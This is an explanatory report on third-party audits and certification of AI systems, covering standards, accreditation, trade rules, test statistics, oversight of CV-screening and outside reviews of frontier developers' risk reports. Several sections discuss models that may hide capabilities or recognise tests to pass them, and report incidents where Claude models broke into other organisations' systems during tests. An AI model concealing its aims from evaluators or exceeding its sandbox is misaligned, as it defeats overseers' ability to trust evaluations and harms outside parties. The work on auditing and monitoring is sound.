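# Independent audits and certification of AI systems: prospects for international agreement and the competition over standards

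## Standards, audits, certificates and accreditation: the basic parts

In an independent AI audit, a body outside the company checks an AI system, a model or the company itself against requirements written in advance. If the result is favourable, the body may issue a certificate so that buyers and regulators can rely on the finding without repeating the work. Makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment have long used such checks to sell their goods in Europe. Companies and governments are now extending the practice to AI. Because AI products cross borders easily, it matters whether one country accepts checks made in another.

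The requirements usually come from a standard, a published document that sets requirements, methods or definitions. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or a contract makes it binding. Standards bodies draft and publish these documents. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work worldwide, and their members are national bodies that take part through technical committees. CEN and CENELEC do the same job for Europe. IEEE, an association of engineers, also publishes standards.

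ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), better known as ISO/IEC 17000, supplies most of the field's vocabulary. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The term covers testing, inspection, auditing, certification and other activities, and an assessment can also show that the requirements are not fulfilled. Agreement has been easy on vocabulary, at least. CEN approved the text unchanged, and the standards bodies of 34 countries, including Serbia, Turkey and the United Kingdom, then had to adopt it and withdraw any standards that conflicted with it. SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is the Slovenian edition.

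### Who does the checking

A hypothetical but typical company in Seoul makes a CV-screening system. An employer uploads a few hundred applications, and the system scores each one against the job description and returns a ranked shortlist. The company built the system on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) that it rents from another developer. It sells the system to employers in Germany, the United States and Singapore, and claims that the system treats equally qualified men and women alike.

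An assessment is first-party if the company's own engineers test the claim, or if a consultant tests it on the company's behalf and under its control. An advertised "external review" may therefore be first-party. If a German employer runs its own trial before buying, the assessment is second-party, because the employer has a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC also count regulators as second parties when they enforce laws that protect consumers and the public, so a government institute that examines an AI model may be doing second-party work even if it has little connection to the developer.

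A third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Independence here means freedom from another's control or authority. The definition does not mention payment, so a laboratory can take the Seoul company's fee and still count as a third party. Whether the fee biases the laboratory's judgement is a question of impartiality, which ISO/IEC define separately as objectivity about the outcome.

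### Tests, inspections, audits, certificates and licences

Testing means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. A laboratory might feed the CV-screening system 5,000 pairs of applications, each pair identical except for the applicant's first name, and count how often the ranking changes. Inspection leaves more to the examiner, who may use professional experience to judge whether something meets general requirements. For example, a specialist might read through the system's training data and decide whether the data is suitable for hiring in Germany.

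In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the subject meets requirements set in advance. The auditor of the Seoul company might pull forty complaints from its files and check whether staff investigated each one within the time the company's procedures allow. Audits can cover products and services as well as procedures, so these activities are not sharply separated. In public debate, people use "audit" more loosely to mean almost any outside scrutiny of an AI system, even when there are no stated requirements.

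The words "testing" and "validation" cause confusion because AI developers already use them for work they do while building a system. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes of DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, argue that this work should be kept separate from conformity assessment. Developers can use any test that helps them improve the product, but a test for conformity assessment must be objective, and a different laboratory must be able to repeat it and compare the results. Kuch and Kirmes think this requires a method that recognised standards bodies have agreed on.

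Certification is a third party's statement that requirements have been fulfilled. The certification body selects material to examine, then tests, inspects or audits it. Before issuing the statement, it reviews whether the evidence is adequate and decides whether it demonstrates that the requirements are fulfilled. Afterwards it repeats some of the checks at intervals to keep the statement valid, which is known as surveillance. When the supplier itself issues such a statement, SIST calls it a declaration. In either case, the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", though a law can attach consequences to it, as European law does for certain standards.

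A licence, unlike a certificate, is permission from a public authority to do what would otherwise be unlawful. For example, a driving examiner finds that a learner meets the requirements, and the state then allows the learner to drive. A government could make a certificate one condition for a licence to sell hiring software, but the certification body would have no power to permit or forbid the sale.

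### The chain of trust

An employer in Munich that receives a certificate for a CV-screening system from an unfamiliar certification body in Seoul cannot judge whether the body's staff understand machine learning or whether they examined more than the marketing material. Accreditation addresses this problem. An accreditation body examines the certification body and formally attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a specified kind of work. Accreditation bodies in the European Union act with government authority, while the authority of those elsewhere may rest on contracts or market acceptance.

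A standards body writes the requirements, an assessor checks whether they are met, and an accreditation body checks the assessor. The regulator or buyer relies on the result. *Artificial Intelligence*, a technical report on conformity assessment for AI (CEN and CENELEC, 2024), sets out the standards that apply at each step. The Seoul company has to meet a standard for its product or its procedures. The certification body has to follow ISO/IEC 17065 if it certifies products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 if it certifies management systems. It may also have to follow rules specific to the subject, such as ISO/IEC 42006 for audits of AI management. Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011. They also assess one another, under a worldwide arrangement meant to get their findings accepted in other countries.

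Kuch and Kirmes write that only an accredited body may certify. The ISO/IEC definition requires a third party but does not mention accreditation, so an unaccredited firm can issue a certificate under that definition. The Munich employer therefore has to look up who issued the document and who, if anyone, accredited the issuer for this kind of work.

The accreditation body examines how the certification body works, but it does not rerun the test with the 5,000 pairs of CVs for each certificate or decide how much bias is too much. If the standard contains no threshold for bias, a competent and honest assessor can issue a valid certificate that leaves the Munich employer's main worry unaddressed, even when the chain of accreditation is unbroken. This is a realistic possibility. Kuch and Kirmes argue, as one might expect from an accreditation body, that the procedures for certifying AI are largely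 in place, and that certification bodies need no new operating rules for AI because the existing ones already cope with complicated products in fields such as medicine. But they concede that there are no objective measures for such things as bias in a dataset or the robustness of a model, and no agreed thresholds or repeatable methods of testing for them.

### What the certificate is about

Certificates for AI can cover four main things: an organisation's way of working, a general-purpose model, a finished system, or a person. Readers often mistake which of these a certificate covers. The table applies all four to the CV-screening example.

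| Object | Usual kind of check, following Kuch and Kirmes | What a good result supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul company | Audit of its management system | Staff follow set procedures for data, complaints and updates | Whether the current version ranks applicants fairly |
| The general-purpose model underneath | Testing, inspection or validation | This version of the model met the stated requirements | How the model behaves once the company has adapted it to CVs |
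| The finished CV-screening system | Product certification, with later surveillance | This system meets the listed requirements for its stated use | Other uses, and the company's other products |
| An auditor | Certification of persons | The auditor has the stated skills | The quality of any particular audit |

Suppose the company obtains a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. The auditors found a written procedure for testing each release for bias, and records showing that staff follow it. A month later, engineers test a new release as required and find that it ranks women lower for engineering jobs. The procedure sets no limit on bias, so a manager can sign the form and approve the release without breaking it, and does. A buyer who took the certificate as proof of fair rankings would be wrong, even though the certificate is genuine and the auditors did their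 job.

It is just as easy to make this mistake with the model. Its developer may have excellent results from an outside laboratory showing that the model refuses to help with weapons, but those results don't show how it handles a CV with a three-year gap. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so an assessor has to choose which uses to test and may not choose the Seoul company's. A certificate for the finished system is also weak evidence that the firm is careful, because a careless firm can submit one good product.

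Assessors of software spend so much time on procedures partly because no laboratory could try every situation a program may meet in use. CEN and CENELEC recall that, for this reason, assessors working under Europe's former rules for medical devices already expected software makers to submit their whole quality system for examination. Kuch and Kirmes extend the reasoning to systems built on deep neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their design. They regard certification of the management system as the only "trust anchor available" for these systems, since a well-run company watches the conditions of use and can limit the harm when the system misbehaves. This is a fair argument for auditing procedures as well as products, but it gives less reason to trust the outcome, because it starts from the premise that no agreed direct measurement exists.

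### Why trade law favours common standards

The Seoul company would like one test in Korea to serve for all its markets. International trade law tends to favor this too. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), covers product rules and product checks that can keep foreign goods out. A government may regulate for a legitimate objective, but its rules must not restrict trade more than the objective requires. Its checks must not be stricter than it needs for adequate confidence in the product.

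Governments must use relevant international standards, where they exist, as a basis for their own technical rules, and they have a similar duty to use international guides on how to carry out conformity assessment. They must also accept the results of foreign assessments "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedure differs from their own. The agreement encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements, under which countries accept one another's assessment results, usually without making their rules the same.

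Each of these duties has limits. A government can set an international standard aside if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate objective. The agreement's open-ended list of such objectives includes national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety and the environment. The duty to accept foreign results applies only if the importing government is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to its own. Kuch and Kirmes describe accreditation as ensuring that other WTO members can recognise an assessor's results as equivalent, but the treaty only requires governments to take accreditation into account as an indication of technical competence, which is just part of what they may want to know.

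If a technical rule serves one of the objectives named in the agreement and follows international standards, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade until someone shows otherwise. A safety rule for AI can qualify for this presumption, but a rule against discrimination in CV screening probably cannot, because equality is not one of the named objectives. The government that made the rule would have to defend it without the presumption.

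AI is also hard to fit into rules that negotiators wrote with physical goods in mind. The agreement covers "all products", and lawyers can dispute whether a CV-screening system that employers use over the internet is a product or a service. When a certified product changes, the agreement lets a government recheck only as much as it needs to be confident that the product still conforms. For a machine, that might mean checking one new part. If the Seoul company replaces the general-purpose model underneath its system, any ranking could change, so the government might need to repeat the whole assessment.

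Despite such doubts, governments have notified AI regulations to the WTO committee that oversees the agreement, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024), a working paper from the World Trade Institute. Governments can debate them there. However, "the WTO is not an AI regulator," according to a discussion paper published by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), and trade law leaves governments to decide what requirements AI systems must meet.

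### The central question

Governments that disagree about values may still be able to agree on how to check claims about AI. Suppose a laboratory in Seoul finds that a hiring system shortlists 24 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women with comparable CVs, a ratio of 0.83. A government that requires a ratio of at least 0.8 would admit the system and one that requires at least 0.9 would not, but both could accept the laboratory's figure. The company would pay for one test instead of two, and the governments could continue to disagree about the threshold.

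The laboratory made choices before it counted anything. It chose to compare men with women, but one government may care as much about age, religion or caste, and another may forbid anyone to collect such data. Somebody also had to decide what made two CVs comparable, including whether three years at home with a child should count against an applicant.

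## What an AI auditor examines and what the findings can show

The company being audited makes some of the choices that shape the audit, because it controls which offices, documents and systems an outsider can see. The choices in a routine certification of an AI management system differ greatly from those in an outside review of a frontier developer, a company whose models are among the most capable.

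### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants a certificate first proposes the audit's scope, meaning the offices, teams and products it will cover. Suppose the maker of the CV-screening system seeks a certificate covering only its development office in Seoul, while a team in Busan adapts the rented general-purpose model to CVs. The auditors should ask how the Seoul office controls the work it receives from Busan, but they won't audit the Busan team, even though its work may affect the rankings most. A careful buyer therefore reads the scope on the certificate first.

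Auditors normally make two visits before they can recommend a certificate, according to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* that LRQA, a certification body, wrote for its customers. The dates, the audit team and the parts of the business to visit are agreed in advance. At the first visit, known as stage 1, the auditors review documents and plan the rest of the audit. The Seoul company would hand over its AI policy, its risk assessment, its assessment of how the system could affect job applicants, and a statement of applicability. That statement gives the company's reasons for adopting or leaving out the controls in Annex A of the standard, such as those on data quality.

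At stage 2 the auditors look for evidence that staff do what the documents describe. An auditor might pick one release, ask for the record of its bias test, interview the engineer who ran the test, and check that the manager who approved the release had the authority to do so. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says this stage usually takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. Auditors cannot read everything in that time, so they work from samples.

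If the company has not met a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One missing test record would probably be minor, but running none of the bias tests required by the procedure would be major. The company must correct a major nonconformity before it can be certified, while a minor one requires only an acceptable plan for correcting it.

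The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the last steps. At a closing meeting, the auditors go through the nonconformities, suggest improvements and say whether they will recommend certification. They then write a formal report, and the certification body decides whether to certify. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires that this decision be made by people who did not carry out the audit.

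The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return each year for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the initial audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, they concentrate on how the management system operates in practice and check a sample of the Annex A controls. To renew the certificate, the company goes through another full audit.

The auditors may never run the CV-screening system themselves. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests what they could miss. The researchers took a system that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an interactive film installation, and assessed it with a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The data held too little information on race and age to judge the system's fairness. Technical tests then revealed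 uneven performance, as well as gaps in the documentation and testing procedures. The researchers corrected the faults and repeated the assessment. The experiment gives good reason to run tests, but because the researchers were assessing a system they had rebuilt themselves, it can't show how well an independent assessor would have done. It also covered only two of the questionnaire's six topics.

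### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers of frontier developers have no equivalent of ISO/IEC 42001 to work from, because there are no agreed requirements for managing the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions. They tend to examine the developer's own safety argument instead. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, doubts that this can count as verification yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra considers companies' current safety claims "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra would rather see outsiders form their own hypotheses about the risk and gather evidence on them, as scientists do.

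METR's October 2026 review is more conventional. It concerns a claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. A misaligned model has aims or tendencies that its developer did not intend. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

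Anthropic's argument has eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they keep hidden. On the models' aims, the company argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment confined to particular circumstances is low. If it is wrong about the aims, Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment were both unnoticed and pervasive. The last two claims are that the company has considered the right threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model.

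Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Based on any one of these alone, it rates pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are independent, but the combined evidence is weaker than it seems if several share a weakness. For example, both the old and the new models might be able to conceal their aims in tests.

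Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report. They did no testing or interviewing for the review and call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made minor edits in response to the company's comments and changed none of the conclusions.

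The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report alone could not have made this correction, but it did not change the overall verdict, which depended on capability.

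Whether a model can recognise tests affects how much a pass should reassure a reviewer. In an invented example, a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and a well-aligned model passes the alignment tests 95 per cent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 5 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 0.6 per cent. If a misaligned model can recognise many of the tests and passes 60 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 6.6 per cent, even though the company can report identical results in both cases.

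METR had given a similarly divided verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but added that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model. A certificate cannot record that a developer's conclusion is right but its argument is inadequate.

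### What each level of access allows

An assessor with access only to a model's outputs gives it tasks and studies the results. METR (2026) did this in June with Claude Mythos 5, before its release, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, but the tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background information about trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. In such tests, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, which may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the assessor set the task badly, or that the model held back.

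Internal documents let an assessor check the company's reasoning and see what it left out. When METR examined the staff survey behind Anthropic's February argument, it found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Documents can also show whether a company's public and private statements differ in emphasis. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. Internal documents are still the company's own account of itself.

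Interviews with staff help an assessor learn how people actually work and which documents to ask for. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on interviews, internal documents and written answers. For a longer assessment in 2026, METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Assessors can't always publish what they learn in interviews. Apollo Research, which assesses whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, began a project at OpenAI in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines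 to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

An assessor with access to a model's internals can study the computations that produce its answers, or retrain a copy to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not. Copies saved at different points in training, known as checkpoints, can help show when an unwanted behaviour appeared. OpenAI agreed to several checks of this kind in the same round of projects. The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, and METR will sample checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. A clean result would be evidence in a model's favour but not proof, because researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's aims from its internals.

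The broadest access given to outside evaluators so far resembles an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team in October. 春夏冬 (2026) writes in a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that the team's six members can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's projects but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

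Even when an auditor has deep access, redactions can leave the public almost as dependent on trust as before. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main conclusions and describes the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, with a few marked exceptions. Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators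 as well as the companies.

The same assessment shows that a stated range can understate the uncertainty in a finding. METR's central estimate was that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows for noise in the data but not for the choice of method, and Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

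Even full access does not help an auditor with records that the company itself has overlooked. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (logs of what its models did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff assembling transcripts that METR had requested found a set that the search had missed, and they discovered a fourth incident in it before METR had read the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

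### What a clean set of tests can show

Suppose the CV-screening system loses an application once in every 10,000 uses, and a laboratory runs 3,000 independent tests. Each test has a 0.9999 probability of passing, so the probability that all of them pass is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 0.74. The laboratory therefore has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing the fault. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would need about 30,000 tests.

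In practice the laboratory does not know the failure rate. It sees 3,000 passes and wants to know how bad the system could still be. The usual method is to look for the failure rate *p* at which a clean run would be just 5 per cent likely:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001.

If the system passes all 3,000 tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. (With no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.) If employers put two million applications a year through the system, a perfect test result is compatible with as many as 2,000 lost applications a year. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

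The same arithmetic applies to samples of paperwork. If an auditor picks forty complaints at random from a large file and finds that staff handled all of them correctly, the share of mishandled complaints could still be about 7 per cent. With a sample of forty, an auditor can detect that staff routinely ignore a procedure, but can't reliably detect that they ignore it one time in a hundred.

These bounds depend on the tests being independent. A laboratory might make 3,000 CVs by putting 100 names into each of thirty templates. If the system loses CVs because of their layout, the laboratory has in effect run about thirty tests, and the upper bound is nearer 1 in 10. The bounds also assume that examiners notice every failure. If they catch only half, a clean result supports a bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

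The measured rate of rare and serious failures can change enormously with the choice of what to count. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one for every 47,000. The second found four in 481 million, or one for every 120 million. The second rate was about 2,500 times lower, but the second search included many transcripts from settings where a break-in was never likely, and the models had not become 2,500 times safer. An auditor cannot learn from either figure how often a model would break into a system when it had both a reason and an opportunity.

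Another difficulty is that frontier models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. METR (2026) said in March that this may have weakened the results of alignment tests on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August argument. If a model behaves well because it recognises the tests, running more of them only gives a more precise measurement of how it behaves when tested.

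Instead of sampling inputs, testers can also write the ones they think are most likely to make the system fail. They will usually find faults faster this way, and one real fault is enough to refute a claim that there are none. But if skilled testers search for a month and find nothing, there is no formula for calculating the system's failure rate from that result.

### Why certificates age

Once the Seoul company has replaced its general-purpose model, the 3,000 passes apply to a product that buyers can no longer get. Developers can try to show that the new version behaves like the old one, but that also requires testing.

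A system can also become riskier while the model stays the same. If the CV-screening system only gives recruiters a ranked list, an experienced recruiter will sometimes notice a strange result. If the employer then connects it to email to send rejections automatically, the same mistake reaches the applicant before anyone has looked at it. Similarly, in the four Claude incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. An assessor who had tested them in a properly closed simulation would not have seen any harm to outsiders.

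METR's agreement with Anthropic is especially likely to become outdated. If a catastrophe seems unlikely mainly because the models aren't capable enough, that reason weakens with each more capable model. Tests also become less useful as models improve. By August, models were scoring so highly on the best of Anthropic's task-based tests for automated research that the tests could no longer distinguish between levels of ability.

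A management-system certificate goes out of date more slowly, since the company's procedures are meant to cope with new versions. But a gap in a company's safeguards could still open and close between two annual audits. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons.

Continuous assessment would have to begin with an exact record of the model version the assessor examined, its instructions, the tools it could use and the data it could reach. The company would have to report changes to any of these, and the parties would need to agree beforehand which changes require new tests. The assessor would need new test material that developers had not trained on, as well as logs and incident reports from real use. Somebody would also need the power to suspend the certificate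 quickly. According to iTeh's listing, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for certification bodies, already provides for special audits, suspension and withdrawal, but a certification body can only use these powers if it learns of the change.

Repeated testing would cost less than it once did, because much of it can run automatically. It would not necessarily give stronger guarantees. A laboratory that runs 3,000 tests on each weekly release will run 156,000 in a year, but it can combine the results only if the releases behave alike. Otherwise the bound for this week's release is still 1 in 1,000.

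There would be too many logs for people to read. In Anthropic's second search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and the company used Claude to review them. An assessor using the same method would first have to measure how often Claude misses misconduct by Claude. The assessor could plant known incidents among the transcripts and count how many Claude finds, although real incidents may be harder to spot.

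## Turning safety and accountability into requirements an auditor can check

Auditors can only look for failures that somebody has defined, however much access they have. "Safe" and "accountable" are too vague to test for. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, gives fairness as an example in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026). Auditors can't check the claim that a system is fair until it is replaced with something specific, such as whether the system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance.

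Turning a broad commitment into a certificate takes six steps. A principle expresses what people want, and a requirement specifies what must be true of the system or the company. A control is whatever the company does to meet the requirement. The auditor examines evidence that the control works, and a pass criterion sets how good the evidence must be. The last step is a consequence if the company fails. Somebody makes a choice at every step, and part of the principle usually gets lost.

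### Accountability: overruling the CV-screening system

Suppose the principle is that a person must answer for each decision to reject a job applicant. Legislators often turn this into a requirement for human oversight, as the EU did for high-risk systems in Article 14 of its AI Act. For a CV-screening system, this might mean that a competent recruiter can overrule its ranking before the employer rejects anyone. The requirement is already narrower than the principle, because the recruiter can intervene but doesn't have to explain anything to the applicant.

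The Seoul company can supply one control, a button for changing the ranking. But the recruiters work for the employer in Munich, so an audit of the Seoul company can show only that the button works. The auditor has to visit the employer to find out whether anyone uses it.

An auditor checking an employer's AI system asks who may overrule it. The employer's policy will probably name someone, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, warns that people with formal authority may not feel free to use it. When Polish job centres introduced a profiling algorithm, a handbook for staff stated that the system recorded every change they made. Staff feared punishment for mistakes and rarely overruled the algorithm. Naming more people does not necessarily help. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested a template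 for documenting oversight by applying it to a hiring process with two official overseers, and found a risk that neither would feel responsible.

Next the auditor needs a log that records, for each application, the system's score, the documents the recruiter opened and for how long, the decision, and the reason for any change. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that organisations analyse every override and sample their decision logs, for example 10 per cent. The sample should include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

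Auditors need to check rejections because recruiters may review only the promising candidates properly. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026), and most believed their managers made the decisions. In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes a manager who reads the answers of candidates the system marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. An auditor who sampled only the shortlist would miss this. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so its findings can't show how common the practice is. They may understate it, because employers with a lot to hide had little reason to volunteer.

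The override rate, the share of rankings that recruiters change, is a poor pass criterion. A rate of two in 1,000 could mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A high rate isn't reassuring either, since the EDPS advises against using a system that needs frequent correction. If the certificate required a minimum rate, recruiters could meet it by regularly reversing a few borderline cases. The Dutch authority sensibly treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation.

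Planting errors is a better test, and both authorities recommend it. The auditor might add fifty invented CVs with wrong scores to the queue and require recruiters to catch at least forty-five. The auditor could also show the same invented CV to two groups of recruiters, giving it a high score for one group and a low score for the other. If 70 per cent of the first group shortlist the candidate and only 25 per cent of the second do, the score strongly influences recruiters' decisions.

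Recruiters can pass the planted-error test and still miss bias. They may notice that the system has given an experienced engineer a score of 12 out of 100, but they can't tell from a single CV that it takes three points off every woman's score. In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five candidates for interview, with four minutes for each choice. Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Some of the simulated biases were deliberately extreme, so 90 per cent is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary hiring.

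Human review can also reduce bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness on their own and 0.791 after recruiters had reviewed them. An auditor therefore has to test at each employer whether oversight works.

Somebody also has to compare groups across many decisions, which can show which decisions need a second look. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates the bias in each decision separately. Reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the highest estimates identified 55 per cent of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6 per cent when decisions were reviewed at random. An auditor would still need a random sample to estimate how common such harm is.

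If the recruiters fail, the employer may have to retrain them, or the certification body may suspend the certificate. This could help future applicants, but those the employer has already wrongly rejected may never hear about the failure. A cheaper audit would protect applicants even less, because the auditor could record that the employer had met the requirement after checking only that an oversight policy existed and that a manager had signed it.

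### Safety: a limit on dangerous capability

For frontier models, the steps come in a slightly different order, because the developer may add the main controls only if a test shows they are needed. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical developer that wants to prevent its model from helping people make biological weapons.

| Step | What the developer writes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
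| Principle | The model must not help cause a catastrophe | |
| Threat | Someone with basic training in biology uses it to make a known pathogen | Experts, new pathogens, cyberattacks, and harm the model causes on its own |
| Test | Volunteers try harmless substitute tasks with and without the model | Attackers who have months to spend, and any steps the substitutes don't resemble |
| Threshold | The model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points or more | Smaller increases, even if very many people use the model |
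| Response | Filters for dangerous requests, and protection against theft of the model | Whether the filters and protection work |
| Consequence | No release until the response is in place | Who can waive the rule |

Suppose 15 of 60 volunteers succeed with the model, and 9 of another 60 succeed without it. The success rates are 25 and 15 per cent. The 10-point difference is below the 15-point threshold, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. The developer passes if the rule applies to the central estimate, but fails if the whole interval must be below the threshold. With the same success rates, the developer would need nearly 500 volunteers in each group to pass the stricter test.

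The rule also affects the developer's incentive to look hard for an increase. If the developer must respond only to a statistically significant increase, a small trial is both the cheapest and the easiest to pass. An auditor should therefore check that the developer fixed the rule and the number of volunteers before the trial began.

The trial can't show whether 15 points is the right threshold. An increase of 10 points means one more success for every ten people who try, so the danger depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success could cause. Even with good estimates of both, somebody would have to decide how much risk the public should bear, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

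If the model crosses the threshold, the auditor can easily confirm that the developer has switched on a filter, but confirming that the filter works is much harder. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in such a filter, and an auditor who checked only that the filter existed would have found nothing wrong during that time.

The consequence of crossing a threshold is weak if the developer enforces its own rule, because the developer can raise the threshold or decide that the evidence falls just short. Outsiders may read the same evidence differently, as METR did when it suggested that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A certificate would add most if someone other than the developer decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, and if a law or contract then prevented the release of any model that had.

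### Process and performance requirements

A process requirement is a step a company must take, such as testing each release for bias. A performance requirement is a result the system must achieve, such as shortlisting women at no less than 0.8 times the rate for comparable men.

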